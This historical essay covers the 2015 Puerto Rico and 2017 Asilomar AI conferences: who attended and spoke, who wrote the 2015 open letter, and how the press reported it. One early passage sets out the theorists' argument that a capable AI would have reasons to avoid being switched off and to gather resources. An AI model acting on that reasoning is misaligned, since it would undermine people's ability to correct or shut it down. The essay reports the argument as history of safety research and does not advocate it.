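# The 2015 Puerto Rico and 2017 Asilomar AI Conferences: What They Changed Between Machine Learning Researchers and AI Risk Theorists

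## AI risk and machine learning before 2015, and two readings of the meetings

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young nonprofit from Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two invitation-only conferences on the future of artificial intelligence, the first in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015 and the second at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in January 2017. The guests included people who build AI systems and people who had argued for years that such systems could one day be catastrophic, along with economists, lawyers and company founders. The Puerto Rico conference led to an open letter, a document on research priorities and a grants programme of about $7 million. The second conference produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles.

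Six months after attending the Puerto Rico conference, Nate Soares predicted in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* that some people would come to see the conference as the birthplace of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. He may well have been right, but it is much less clear who influenced whom. Perhaps the people who build AI took over deciding what safety research is about, or perhaps they mostly gave credibility to worries that other people had already worked out.

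### The builders and the worriers

Machine learning (ML) researchers build or study systems that improve from data instead of following hand-written rules, as older programs did. By 2014 the leading method was deep learning, in which a network of simple units stacked in many layers turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. To train the network, researchers show it examples, measure how wrong its answers are, and slightly adjust its millions of internal numbers to reduce the error. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered such a network in ImageNet, a yearly image recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up.

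In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Puerto Rico meeting, Bart Selman explained why this mattered well beyond photographs. For half a century AI researchers had worked on planning, search and reasoning while assuming that perception would "somehow" be taken care of. Even Stanley, the driverless car of 2005, drove what Selman called "blind". Now machines were starting to see and hear, and researchers could apply those older techniques to what the machines perceived. The core ideas about neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but researchers had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Many had given up on neural networks in the meantime, and Selman noted that the field had not seen the advance coming.

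In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The price was never official. The news report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) put it at $400 million to $500 million, and later accounts give higher figures.

The other group was far smaller. Its members, called risk theorists here, argued from philosophy, decision theory or mathematics that very capable AI could be disastrous. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley worked on the mathematics. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and his book *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, brought the argument to a wide public.

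Roughly, the argument is that a capable system given almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish the task if it is off. It has a similar reason to gather resources. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which accompanied the open letter, described both as natural subgoals and cited earlier papers by Bostrom and by Steve Omohundro. The argument also holds that greater intelligence does not by itself give a system goals that people would approve of. If an AI able to improve itself quickly became far more capable than people, a conjecture known as the intelligence explosion, there might be no time to correct a mistake, so its goals would have to be right beforehand.

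MIRI's researchers took that last step seriously. In one problem they studied, an AI tries to prove, before rewriting itself, that the new version will be safe. Gödel showed that a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so the AI cannot, in the obvious way, prove that a successor reasoning with the same system is safe. Whether there is a way around this is a real question in logic, but nobody needed a neural network, or any working AI, to study it.

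Soares, who headed MIRI when he gave the estimate, said that fewer than five people worked full time on alignment in mid-2014. A year later, MIRI had a research team of three. His estimate calls for some caution because he gave it just before a fundraiser, in a post about how fast things were growing, and because it depends on what counts as alignment work. FHI, for instance, employed Daniel Dewey as a research fellow on "machine superintelligence". But even if the true figure was two or three times higher, the group had fewer than 15 people.

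So machine learning researchers had working systems but little theory of where they might lead, and the risk theorists had the reverse. The theorists relied largely on donations and published on blogs, in books and in their own technical reports, so a machine learning researcher could spend a whole career without having to answer them. Predictions of human-level AI also met with disbelief. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had long put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 percent. He told TIME in 2023 that many people had found such talk "completely bonkers", and that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, had thought him "pretty crazy".

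Legg's career also shows that the two groups overlapped. At one company at least, the people building AI had for years been the same people who worried about it. Legg had written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* before he helped to found DeepMind, which became one of the world's leading deep learning companies. The journalist Hal Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that the company's name first appeared in public in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI ran under its earlier name. Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, had gone there to meet the investor Peter Thiel, who later provided £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million. When Google bought DeepMind, The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported that the deal included an AI ethics board. Hodson, relying on an anonymous source, goes further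 and says that a contract gave the board control over any artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at practically any mental task) that DeepMind might build.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Mainstream AI researchers had considered the theorists' question once before. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and co-chaired it with Selman. According to the terms of reference AAAI published, the panel would address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", wording that suggests some skepticism about those anxieties.

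The panel split into three groups, covering long-term control, shorter-term problems, and law and ethics. After months of email and telephone calls, its members met at Asilomar in February 2009. They chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the comparison was limited, because the biologists had faced an urgent problem, with a moratorium on some research already in force, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

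Horvitz and Selman reported the panel's "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about any large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term control suggested outreach to explain to outsiders how unlikely the radical outcomes were. But the panel's support for further research turned out to matter more than its skepticism. Panelists agreed that it would be worthwhile to study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study its likelihood.

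The AI risk theorists did not take part in the 2009 panel, though it is sometimes seen as a first attempt to bring the two sides together. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the chairs, and none came from MIRI or FHI. The panelists read earlier writings on the intelligence explosion and judged them without their authors present, alongside the fears of science-fiction writers. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared a Turing Award for deep learning, were not on the list either. The the panel's scepticism was that of established AI researchers shortly before deep learning changed the field.

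### The Future of Life Institute and its two conferences

FLI's five founders were Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of MIT. Tallinn, a programmer who had made his fortune with Skype, had ties to nearly everyone in this history. He was an early investor in DeepMind and had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and FLI's allies clearly saw reducing such risks as its purpose. CSER announced the launch in 2014 under the title *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts*, and the Future of Humanity Institute announced it in similar terms.

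Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) and Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, give the dates and backers of the two meetings:

- **24 May 2014.** FLI holds its launch event at MIT.
- **2–5 January 2015.** "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", San Juan, Puerto Rico. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provide money and organisation.
- **3–5 January 2017.** Workshop at Asilomar for the researchers who had received FLI grants.
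- **5–8 January 2017.** "Beneficial AI 2017", also at Asilomar. The sponsors of the event are Tallinn, Elon Musk, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Alexander Tamas, and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines.

Most of the backers had a prior interest in the subject. Even Tamas, the least familiar of them, already had a fellowship named after him at FHI, which Dewey held to work on superintelligence. The exception is the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, an academic research centre that appears among the backers only in 2017.

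### What may have happened

One reading is that machine learning researchers gained more say over which problems the field works on. The best argument for it is the number of people involved. If fewer than five people work on a subject, a few dozen newcomers with grants, students and laboratories will outnumber them within a year or two and will choose problems on which they can run experiments. The theorists could hardly have prevented this. Some people close to the meetings also saw it this way at the time. In CSER (2017), the centre's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, praised "such strong leadership from the AI community" in drafting and supporting the Asilomar principles.

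The rival reading is that ML researchers mainly supplied legitimacy, the standing an idea gains when respected people endorse it, whether or not they change it. The best evidence comes from Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which hosted the meetings. In the institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), he wrote that the 2015 letter "merely spoke in vague terms" about keeping AI beneficial. He said the 2017 principles had "real teeth" because they name superintelligence, existential risk and AI that keeps improving itself, "yet are signed by a veritable who's who" of the field's leading researchers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had used those terms for years, and the "yet" suggests that Tegmark was pleased by who had signed. He also called the whole effort "mainstreaming", which describes spreading an idea rather than replacing it. But annual reports are partly for donors, and a president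 has every reason to present events as his own plan working out. Some signatories may also have really changed their minds, in which case they were endorsing views they now held, not lending their standing to someone else's.

Machine learning researchers and AI risk theorists may also have influenced each other. Soares went to Puerto Rico expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, and by his account he found a consensus forming instead, which looks like a success for the theorists. But MIRI had also written a series of overview papers on its technical agenda specially for the conference, so the prospect of an academic audience was already changing how the theorists presented their work before it began.

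Finally, the meetings may have reflected a change that was happening anyway. Selman told the Puerto Rico audience that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and struck the field as too alarmist. Five years later, he said, "a good fraction of AI researchers" felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. That explanation does not involve the conference. CRASSH, a humanities centre at Cambridge University, published a post on the open letter that likewise answered "why now?" with deep learning and related methods.

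Institutions were also taking up the subject. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) described a long-running programme at Stanford that Horvitz had proposed early that year as a successor to the AAAI panel. Stanford accepted it in June, and its list of topics included the loss of control of AI systems. This evidence is not conclusive. Selman gave an impression that was not based on a survey. Listing loss of control as a topic did not mean that Horvitz shared the fear, and he was still much less worried than Bostrom: "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted."

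These possibilities lead to different expectations about the record.

| If this is right | Who drafted the texts | Who spoke | Who got the money | Whose problems people later worked on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML researchers gained agenda-setting weight | ML researchers wrote them, or visibly changed them | ML researchers led the sessions on risk as well as those on capability | University and industry groups, for problems they proposed themselves | Problems that show up in trained systems; theory-first work becomes a sideline |
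| ML researchers mainly lent legitimacy | FLI and risk theorists wrote; ML researchers commented and signed | Theorists held the sessions on superintelligence | Groups already working on AI risk, or ML groups working from the theorists' list | The theorists' earlier problems, under better-known names |
| Influence ran both ways | Both; old worries restated in technical terms | Both, on the same panels | Joint projects | Old worries turned into experiments |
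| The change was already under way | Whoever wrote them mostly restated what AI researchers had said before 2015 | Researchers who arrived already concerned | People with related work in progress | Much the same problems, taken up as readily by researchers who stayed away |

The rows overlap, as Stuart Russell's work shows. Russell, of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, a method in which a system works out what someone wants by watching what they do. If a young researcher took it up after 2015 because *Superintelligence* had alarmed her, her technique would come from machine learning and her motive from a philosopher, so it matters both where a problem began and why people turned to it. Russell was also not a deep learning specialist. A tally that counts him with the people who were then training large networks could show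 "AI researchers" in charge when most of the people training those networks were not involved.

The legitimacy reading could also be right about 2015 but wrong about 2025, because legitimacy can turn into influence over the research agenda. Once respected people have signed, students find it safe to join, and ten years later those students decide what the field studies.

Much of the evidence that would settle the matter is lost. FLI barred journalists from the Puerto Rico conference and shared no one's remarks without permission, and on both full days everyone was scheduled for about two hours of breakout sessions on the beach. If anyone changed their mind in those sessions, the evidence is mostly what they chose to say about it later.

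## Who attended and who spoke in 2015 and 2017

FLI published records of who attended both conferences. For Puerto Rico, it compiled a booklet of biographies and posted the programme with a captioned group photograph. For Asilomar, it posted a longer programme and a list of names. These are enough to count the attendees and identify the speakers, but there is no record of the conversations on the beach.

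### Sorting the guests

The Future of Life Institute's booklet, *The Future of AI* (2015), contains 77 biographies. Seven more people appear in the photograph, including the writer Sam Harris and JB Straubel of Tesla, for a total of 84. In FLI's review of the year, *2015*, Conn (2015) puts the attendance at about 80.

The 2015 counts below cover the 77 people with biographies, each placed in one group by their main job at the time. Deep learning specialists are people who worked mainly on deep neural networks or directed research at a company built on them. Risk theorists are people who worked for MIRI, FHI or CSER, or had helped to found one of them. People who mainly ran or financed companies or charities count as company and funding figures. That group includes Jaan Tallinn, although he co-founded both CSER and FLI, and Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder of DeepMind.

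Some of the counts are ranges because four people fit two groups. Shane Legg helped run the research at DeepMind, but his biography in the booklet covers his doctoral work on "theoretical models of super intelligent machines" and omits DeepMind. Paul Christiano was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley who had also worked with MIRI. Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard and one of FLI's founders. Richard Mallah headed AI research at a software company and helped FLI organise the meeting.

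| Group | Biographies, 2015 | On the programme, 2015 | On the programme, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning specialists | 2–3 | 1–2 | 6–7 |
| Other AI and ML researchers | 21–24 | 10–11 | 13–15 |
| Risk theorists | 13–15 | 2–3 | 4–5 |
| Economists and lawyers | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Company and funding figures | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| FLI organisers | 4–6 | 0–1 | 0–2 |
| Everyone else (philosophers, physicists, officials and so on) | 10 | 3 | 10 |
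| Total | 77 | 29 | 50 |

The two programme columns count everyone who gave a talk or sat on a panel at the main conferences, excluding the welcome remarks. Some of these people could be classified differently. Under a looser rule, Tomaso Poggio of MIT, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind could all count as deep learning specialists, but there would still be at most six such specialists on the Puerto Rico programme.

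Most of the AI researchers who met the risk theorists in 2015 were not behind the recent breakthroughs. Bart Selman, Francesca Rossi and David Parkes worked on reasoning, preferences and the border between computer science and economics. Tom Mitchell and Thomas Dietterich had helped to found machine learning as a field, long before deep learning became dominant. Some of the researchers had also considered AI risk before. At least five of the 25 people on the 2008–09 AAAI panel came to Puerto Rico: Selman, Mitchell, Dietterich, Parkes and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. This is consistent with a change already under way among established AI researchers, though FLI may simply have started its invitations from the panel's list.

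The thirteen risk theorists were a large share of the people who did that work for a living, while the two dozen AI researchers were a tiny sample, chosen by the organisers, of a field with many thousands of members. Agreement among the guests is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought.

Speaking slots were also not proportional to attendance. All eight economists and lawyers had a talk or a panel seat in Puerto Rico. Of the 13 to 15 risk theorists, only Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky did, plus Legg if he counts as a risk theorist. The programme lists each panel's members after the words "panelists include", so a few more people may have sat on the panels.

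### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The scientific organising committee had eleven members. Eight were AI researchers: Demis Hassabis and Legg of DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google, and the academics Rossi, Stuart Russell, Selman and Murray Shanahan. The other three were Max Tegmark, Suleyman and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The committee included all three founders of DeepMind and nobody from MIRI or FHI.

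The committee's membership suggests that AI researchers shaped the meeting, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because such committees can do a great deal of work or almost none, and FLI has not published what this one did. Horvitz and Norvig may not have attended, since they have no biographies in the booklet and are not in the photograph. The seven local organisers, who presumably did much of the daily work, all belonged to FLI's circle.

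Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio do not appear in the booklet or the photograph. Nobody has published the list of invitations, so their absence does not show that they declined. Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student and one of the three people behind the 2012 ImageNet result, was the closest they had to a representative. He attended as a research scientist at Google, before he helped found OpenAI in December 2015. The printed programme lists no talk or panel seat for him.

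The first morning had a review talk on each of the conference's four themes. Ryan Calo covered law, Brynjolfsson covered economics, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, covered how and when human-level AI might come. Russell spoke on the long-term future of AI, so the first person to raise that subject with the whole conference was a computer scientist rather than one of the theorists.

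After an afternoon on the labour market, the conference turned to human-level AI on the second day. In the morning, Hassabis, Mitchell and Dileep George, a founder of the brain-inspired AI company Vicarious, spoke on whether, when and how it would arrive. According to the programme that the Future of Life Institute posted, the organisers put off questions about "whether machines will have goals, about ethics, etc." until a four o'clock session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke at that session, followed by a panel with Legg, Shanahan, Yudkowsky and Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist who had predicted in 1993 that superhuman AI would end the human era.

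Two of the eight people listed for this session were risk theorists, or three counting Legg, and Selman and Shanahan were professors with long careers in AI. This suggests that AI researchers were not there mainly to lend their names. But the organisers asked questions that the theorists had been asking for years: how to keep a dangerous AI confined (the "containment problem") and whether "friendly AI" was possible. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term. His entry in the booklet credits him with a role in developing its foundations, and another theorist, Benja Fallenstein, also used the term to describe her research.

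Although AI researchers had a say about danger, almost none of the risk theorists had a formal say about how AI works or how fast it was advancing. None of the seven people listed for the morning session on human-level AI came from MIRI, FHI or CSER. This could be seen as deference to expertise, but it also meant that the theorists' assumptions about future machines went untested in the session best suited to testing them, unless someone in the audience raised the subject.

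### Asilomar, January 2017

The second meeting was about twice as large. Conn lists 156 people by name, and IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, gives a round 150. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical article on the Asilomar principles, puts the attendance at over 1,000, which can't be right and may refer to the people who later signed the principles. Conn's list omits at least two people who were on the programme, Hassabis and Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of AAAI.

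The 2017 list gives names without jobs, so any sorting of it is rougher than for 2015. About 50 of the 156 guests were AI or ML researchers, roughly ten of them deep learning specialists, and about 20 were risk theorists. AI and ML researchers made up around a third of the guests and about two fifths of the speakers and panelists at both meetings. The
 risk theorists' share of the programme also hardly changed.

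Deep learning researchers had six or seven places on the 2017 programme, up from one or two in 2015. Bengio gave one of the opening keynotes, and LeCun, by then head of AI research at Facebook, gave one of the three talks on human-level AI. Andrew Ng of Baidu and Jürgen Schmidhuber, another veteran of neural networks, sat on panels. Ian Goodfellow, who had invented generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make convincing fakes by trying to fool another, also attended. Hinton was absent, as he had been in 2015. A conference that wanted prominent AI researchers in 2017 could hardly have avoided inviting people who worked on deep learning, whatever its subject.

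OpenAI, barely a year old, sent at least seven people. Besides Sutskever and Goodfellow, they included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Catherine Olsson and Christiano, who had left Berkeley for the company. Krakovna was now at DeepMind, and Owain Evans, a doctoral student at MIT in 2015, had joined FHI. Some people now had two printed affiliations. Jan Leike was listed as "FHI/DeepMind", and Andrew Critch belonged to both MIRI and Russell's new centre at Berkeley. Four guests in 2015 had been hard to place in either group, but by 2017 people were starting to build careers across both, so counts that treat the groups as separate are less informative for that year.

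By 2017 the organising committee had shrunk to seven members, all of whom had served in 2015: Brynjolfsson, Horvitz, Norvig, Rossi, Russell, Selman and Tegmark. Shanahan and the three founders of DeepMind, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, had left and had not been replaced. This left the committee without a deep learning specialist, although far more of them spoke in 2017 than in 2015. FLI gave no reason for the departures. The DeepMind founders probably had not broken with the conference, because all three were on the programme.

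The sessions followed much the same order as in 2015, with economics first, followed by human-level AI, superintelligence, and law and ethics. In 2015 the organisers had asked the speakers on human-level AI to put off questions about goals. In 2017 they asked the same session how to make future systems robust, "so that they do what we want without crashing, malfunctioning or getting hacked". They had moved the wish for AI that does what people want into the builders' part of the programme and listed it with bugs and security holes, as a concern an engineer would recognise.

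The superintelligence session opened with talks by Legg, Bostrom and Tallinn, followed by two panels. On the larger one, Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk, Harris and the philosopher David Chalmers discussed likely outcomes with Selman, Russell, Hassabis and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, who was then at Google. On the smaller one, Amodei, Legg, Krakovna, Mallah, Stefano Ermon of Stanford and Nate Soares of MIRI discussed a technical research agenda. Soares was the only one of the six from a theory-first group. If these panels reflect who had a say over the agenda, by 2017 the theorists were a minority in discussions of what to work on, though Bostrom still gave one of the main talks on why it mattered.

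The famous newcomers, Bengio, LeCun, Ng and Schmidhuber, spoke about progress and what was still missing, and did not speak in the superintelligence session. The deep learning specialists who did were Hassabis, Legg and Amodei, all from DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that already took the theorists' concerns seriously. Legg had been worried about AI since before DeepMind existed, and OpenAI's founders had cited the dangers of AI as a reason for starting the company.

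The scheduling may have been deliberate as well. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who attended, wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that the organisers' approach was to offer several days on topics such as jobs and weapons and "sandwich an afternoon on superintelligence into the middle". Guests could then tell colleagues they had come for the economics. The Puerto Rico programme similarly put the intelligence explosion on the last full afternoon, just before the banquet. Alexander was partly joking, and organisers have ordinary reasons to put their liveliest session in that slot. But he described a meeting designed to make superintelligence a respectable subject, which supports the view that the AI researchers were there largely to lend legitimacy.

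Blue and Hogan go further, writing that many of the speakers were well-known promoters of longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a leading moral priority. They name Bostrom, Kurzweil and Musk. This is too strong for the conference as a whole, since only four or five of the 50 people on the programme were risk theorists, or seven or eight counting Tallinn, Musk and Kurzweil. It fits the superintelligence afternoon much better, since Bostrom and Tallinn gave two of its three talks. The theorists' allies were also well placed despite their small numbers. As CSER noted, all three of its founders, Martin Rees, Huw Price and Tallinn, gave talks or sat on panels, and Rees and Price did so in the sessions on policy and ethics.

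Alexander also noticed that the guests were mostly American and European. When they discussed a possible arms race in AI, they realised they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. Ng worked for Baidu, a Chinese company, but was based mostly in California.

### The workshop for grant recipients

The two days before the Asilomar conference were more technical. Twenty-five grant recipients gave 26 talks on their work.

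The organisers grouped 18 of these talks into three technical sessions. The first was on value learning, which means getting a machine to work out what people want, for instance from their behaviour, when nobody can write it down completely. Russell, Rossi, Evans, Adrian Weller of Cambridge and Vincent Conitzer of Duke spoke there. The second covered verification, safe self-modification and complexity. Verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, which computer scientists had done for decades with chips and software. The third covered control and how a system can recognise and handle its own uncertainty, for example by noticing when a situation is unlike any it has met before. Its seven speakers included Dietterich, Christiano, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Percy Liang of Stanford.

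Fifteen of the 18 technical talks came from people outside MIRI and FHI, but the subjects had more mixed origins. One session combined safe self-modification, which MIRI had been studying through Gödel's theorem, with verification, a field in which Selman and Ermon were already established. The session ended with a panel on whether an AI that improved itself would take off quickly, slowly or never. Risk theorists had framed this question and had argued about "takeoff" speeds among themselves for years. On the panel, Katja Grace and Critch from MIRI discussed it with five AI and computer science researchers who had more conventional careers: Selman, Ermon, Ramana Kumar, Bas Steunebrink and Toby Walsh.

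The workshop also had what the organisers called a "red-team" panel, meaning one that looks for ways a plan could fail. Amodei, Leike, Liang, Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, discussed what could go wrong with AI at human level or beyond and how to avoid it. This was Yudkowsky's only listed appearance in 2017. Two years earlier he had spoken to the whole conference on the intelligence explosion panel. He was not on the main programme at Asilomar, where Soares spoke for MIRI. The change could mean that he had lost influence, or only that the organisers thought he would be more useful in a technical discussion.

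None of the deep learning specialists on the main programme gave a grant talk, although Amodei and Schmidhuber gave short "lightning talks" after lunch on the first day. Most of the technical safety research presented came from university researchers in other areas of AI, which weakens any claim that the people training the largest networks had taken over the agenda by January 2017.

The other eight talks covered governance and ethics, education, and a project by Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford group close to FHI. The theorists and their allies were more prominent in these talks. Bostrom spoke on governance. Anna Salamon, who ran a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills, and Christiano discussed how to educate and mentor new AI safety researchers, and Critch chaired the session. People with ties to MIRI therefore led the discussion of how to train newcomers,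 which gave them influence because the field still had few people.

### What the rules kept private

The Chatham House Rule usually lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting as long as they don't reveal who said it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used the name in 2015 for a stricter rule against sharing anyone's remarks without permission, though most of the speakers later posted their talks, according to FLI's *AI conference* (2015). In 2017 FLI called the arrangement a "FrieNDA", a pun on the non-disclosure agreement, and posted slides and videos with each speaker's approval. Slate Star Codex reported that the policy allowed general impressions but discouraged blow-by-blow accounts of who said what, so that people would not worry about how others might report their remarks.

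The rules probably made people franker, but they also made the surviving record lopsided. FLI posted slides for 13 of the 17 talks in Puerto Rico, all except those by Calo, the lawyer David Vladeck, Musk and Hassabis. The case about an intelligence explosion is easy to read today because Bostrom's, Selman's and Tallinn's slides are available, but there are no slides from Hassabis, the only clear deep learning specialist to give a talk. FLI filmed and posted nearly everything at Asilomar, but it lists no slides or separate video for Legg's talk on superintelligence.

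Lists also can't show who talked to whom. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher who was at Asilomar recalls distinct groups there, with the academics averse to speculating about the future. The groups could have shared panels and still mostly kept to themselves. Neither programme gives topics for the two-hour breakout sessions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), groups at Asilomar used theirs to discuss which principles everyone could agree on. There is no list of speakers for these sessions, the only part of the conference where every guest could help shape a text.

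## What the 2015 open letter and research priorities document said

The Puerto Rico conference produced two texts, a four-paragraph open letter and a twelve-page research priorities document. FLI released the letter on 11 January 2015, six days after the conference ended, with the research priorities document attached. Thousands of people signed the letter, but nearly all the detail about what safety researchers should work on is in the attachment, which has three authors.

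### A letter that was easy to sign

Russell and colleagues began the letter by describing AI researchers' remarkable progress on speech recognition, driverless cars and machine translation, and said companies now had good reason to pay for more. They called the potential benefits "huge" and said that even the end of disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". They then asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", and it mentions "potential pitfalls" without naming any particular danger. The only earlier project it names is the AAAI panel of 2008–09, whose members had mostly doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen.

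It is unclear who wrote the open letter. BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* credited FLI with the draft, and much of the wording also appears in the introduction to the research priorities document. AAAI's *AI Magazine* reprinted both texts at the end of 2015. Its online record for the letter lists ten authors: Russell, Tom Dietterich, Eric Horvitz, Bart Selman, Francesca Rossi, the three founders of DeepMind and the two founders of Vicarious. These are the first ten signatories, so a cataloguer probably just copied the names from the top of the list. As a result, readers who look the letter up there will see only authors from AI research and AI companies, and nobody from FLI, MIRI or FHI.

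Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, none of whom had been in Puerto Rico, signed the letter, as did Ilya Sutskever and Peter Norvig. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky also signed, with at least ten of their colleagues from FHI and MIRI. When the letter by Russell and colleagues appeared in *AI Magazine*, the editor counted nearly 7,000 signatures. FLI later reported over 8,000, and the counter on its website has reached 11,251. These totals are less informative than the names because anyone could sign online, and the editor's note mentions filmmakers, futurists and health-care professionals among the signatories.

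The deep learning pioneers Hinton, LeCun and Bengio probably signed the letter after its release. On release day, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported just over 70 signatures and named a dozen or so prominent signatories. The three were not among those named, and CSER would hardly have left them out if they had signed. *AI Magazine* places them 11th to 13th in a list of the earliest signatories, supposedly in order of signing, but the order looks arranged because AI researchers and executives fill the first 35 places, while Bostrom is 45th and Yudkowsky 48th. If the three did sign late, they endorsed a finished text and had no part in the discussions behind it.

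What did a signature commit anyone to? Roughly, to the view that AI was progressing steadily, that its effects on society would grow, that research on making it robust and beneficial was "important and timely", and that people could start on some of this research straight away. It did not commit anyone to a date for human-level AI, to a slowdown, or to the belief that AI might kill people. Nor did it clearly commit anyone to the problems in the attachment, which the authors offered only as examples. (The attached version carries the date 23 January, so the first signatories may have seen an earlier draft.)

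Yet later in 2015 Russell and colleagues described the letter's signatures as being "in support of the research priorities outlined here", which goes further than the letter's wording. LeCun could sign in good faith without any opinion on Gödel's theorem and self-modifying machines, and then have his name cited in support of a document that recommends studying them. Although the letter linked to that document, so a careful signatory knew roughly what was in it, this is still the clearest case in either text of AI researchers lending their credibility to problems that other people had chosen.

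### Reported as a warning

Many news reports were more dramatic than the letter itself. Statt's (2015) CNET report, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though it placed this decades away. The BBC's headline said experts had pledged to "rein in" AI research, but they had made no such pledge. Its report also quoted Stephen Hawking's remark from the previous month that AI could "spell the end of the human race". Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* quoted the same remark.

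The body of Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* was more careful than its headline. Its writer, who had also signed the letter, explained that the signatories did not want a ban. But he thought they wanted "responsible oversight", and the letter contains no request for oversight, only for research. Some of the coverage was closer to the text. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) had a headline that most signatories could have accepted, and the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) presented two of the university's professors as advocating research.

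The angriest response, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and accused other journalists of lying about it. Selman said the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and raise nearer problems, such as whether a mortgage lender's software might dig too far into an applicant's data. He told the magazine that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and that "a few people" could look into it. Viktoriya Krakovna of FLI was alarmed that reporters wrote about little besides superintelligence, because she had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible.

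Then Elon Musk promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might never recover. The writer added an update admitting to having underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. So the alarmed journalists had misread the letter, but they were partly right about the people behind it. FLI does not seem to have minded the attention much, since *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) listed CNET, the BBC and Popular Science as sample coverage. The letter's wording was vague enough to suit both Selman, who hoped it would draw attention away from superintelligence, and some of its backers, who hoped for the opposite.

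The suspicion that the signatories were against AI lasted throughout 2015. In December a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, called them Luddites. Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites* that managing the effects of powerful technology was "common sense". The conclusion of the research priorities document also gained a paragraph rejecting the label "anti-AI".

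The 2015 letter was much milder than FLI's later ones. El Cronista's *Temer o no temer* described the 2015 letter's tone as mostly optimistic and contrasted it with FLI's 2023 letter, which warned that AI laboratories were in an out-of-control race. In September 2025 FLI went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

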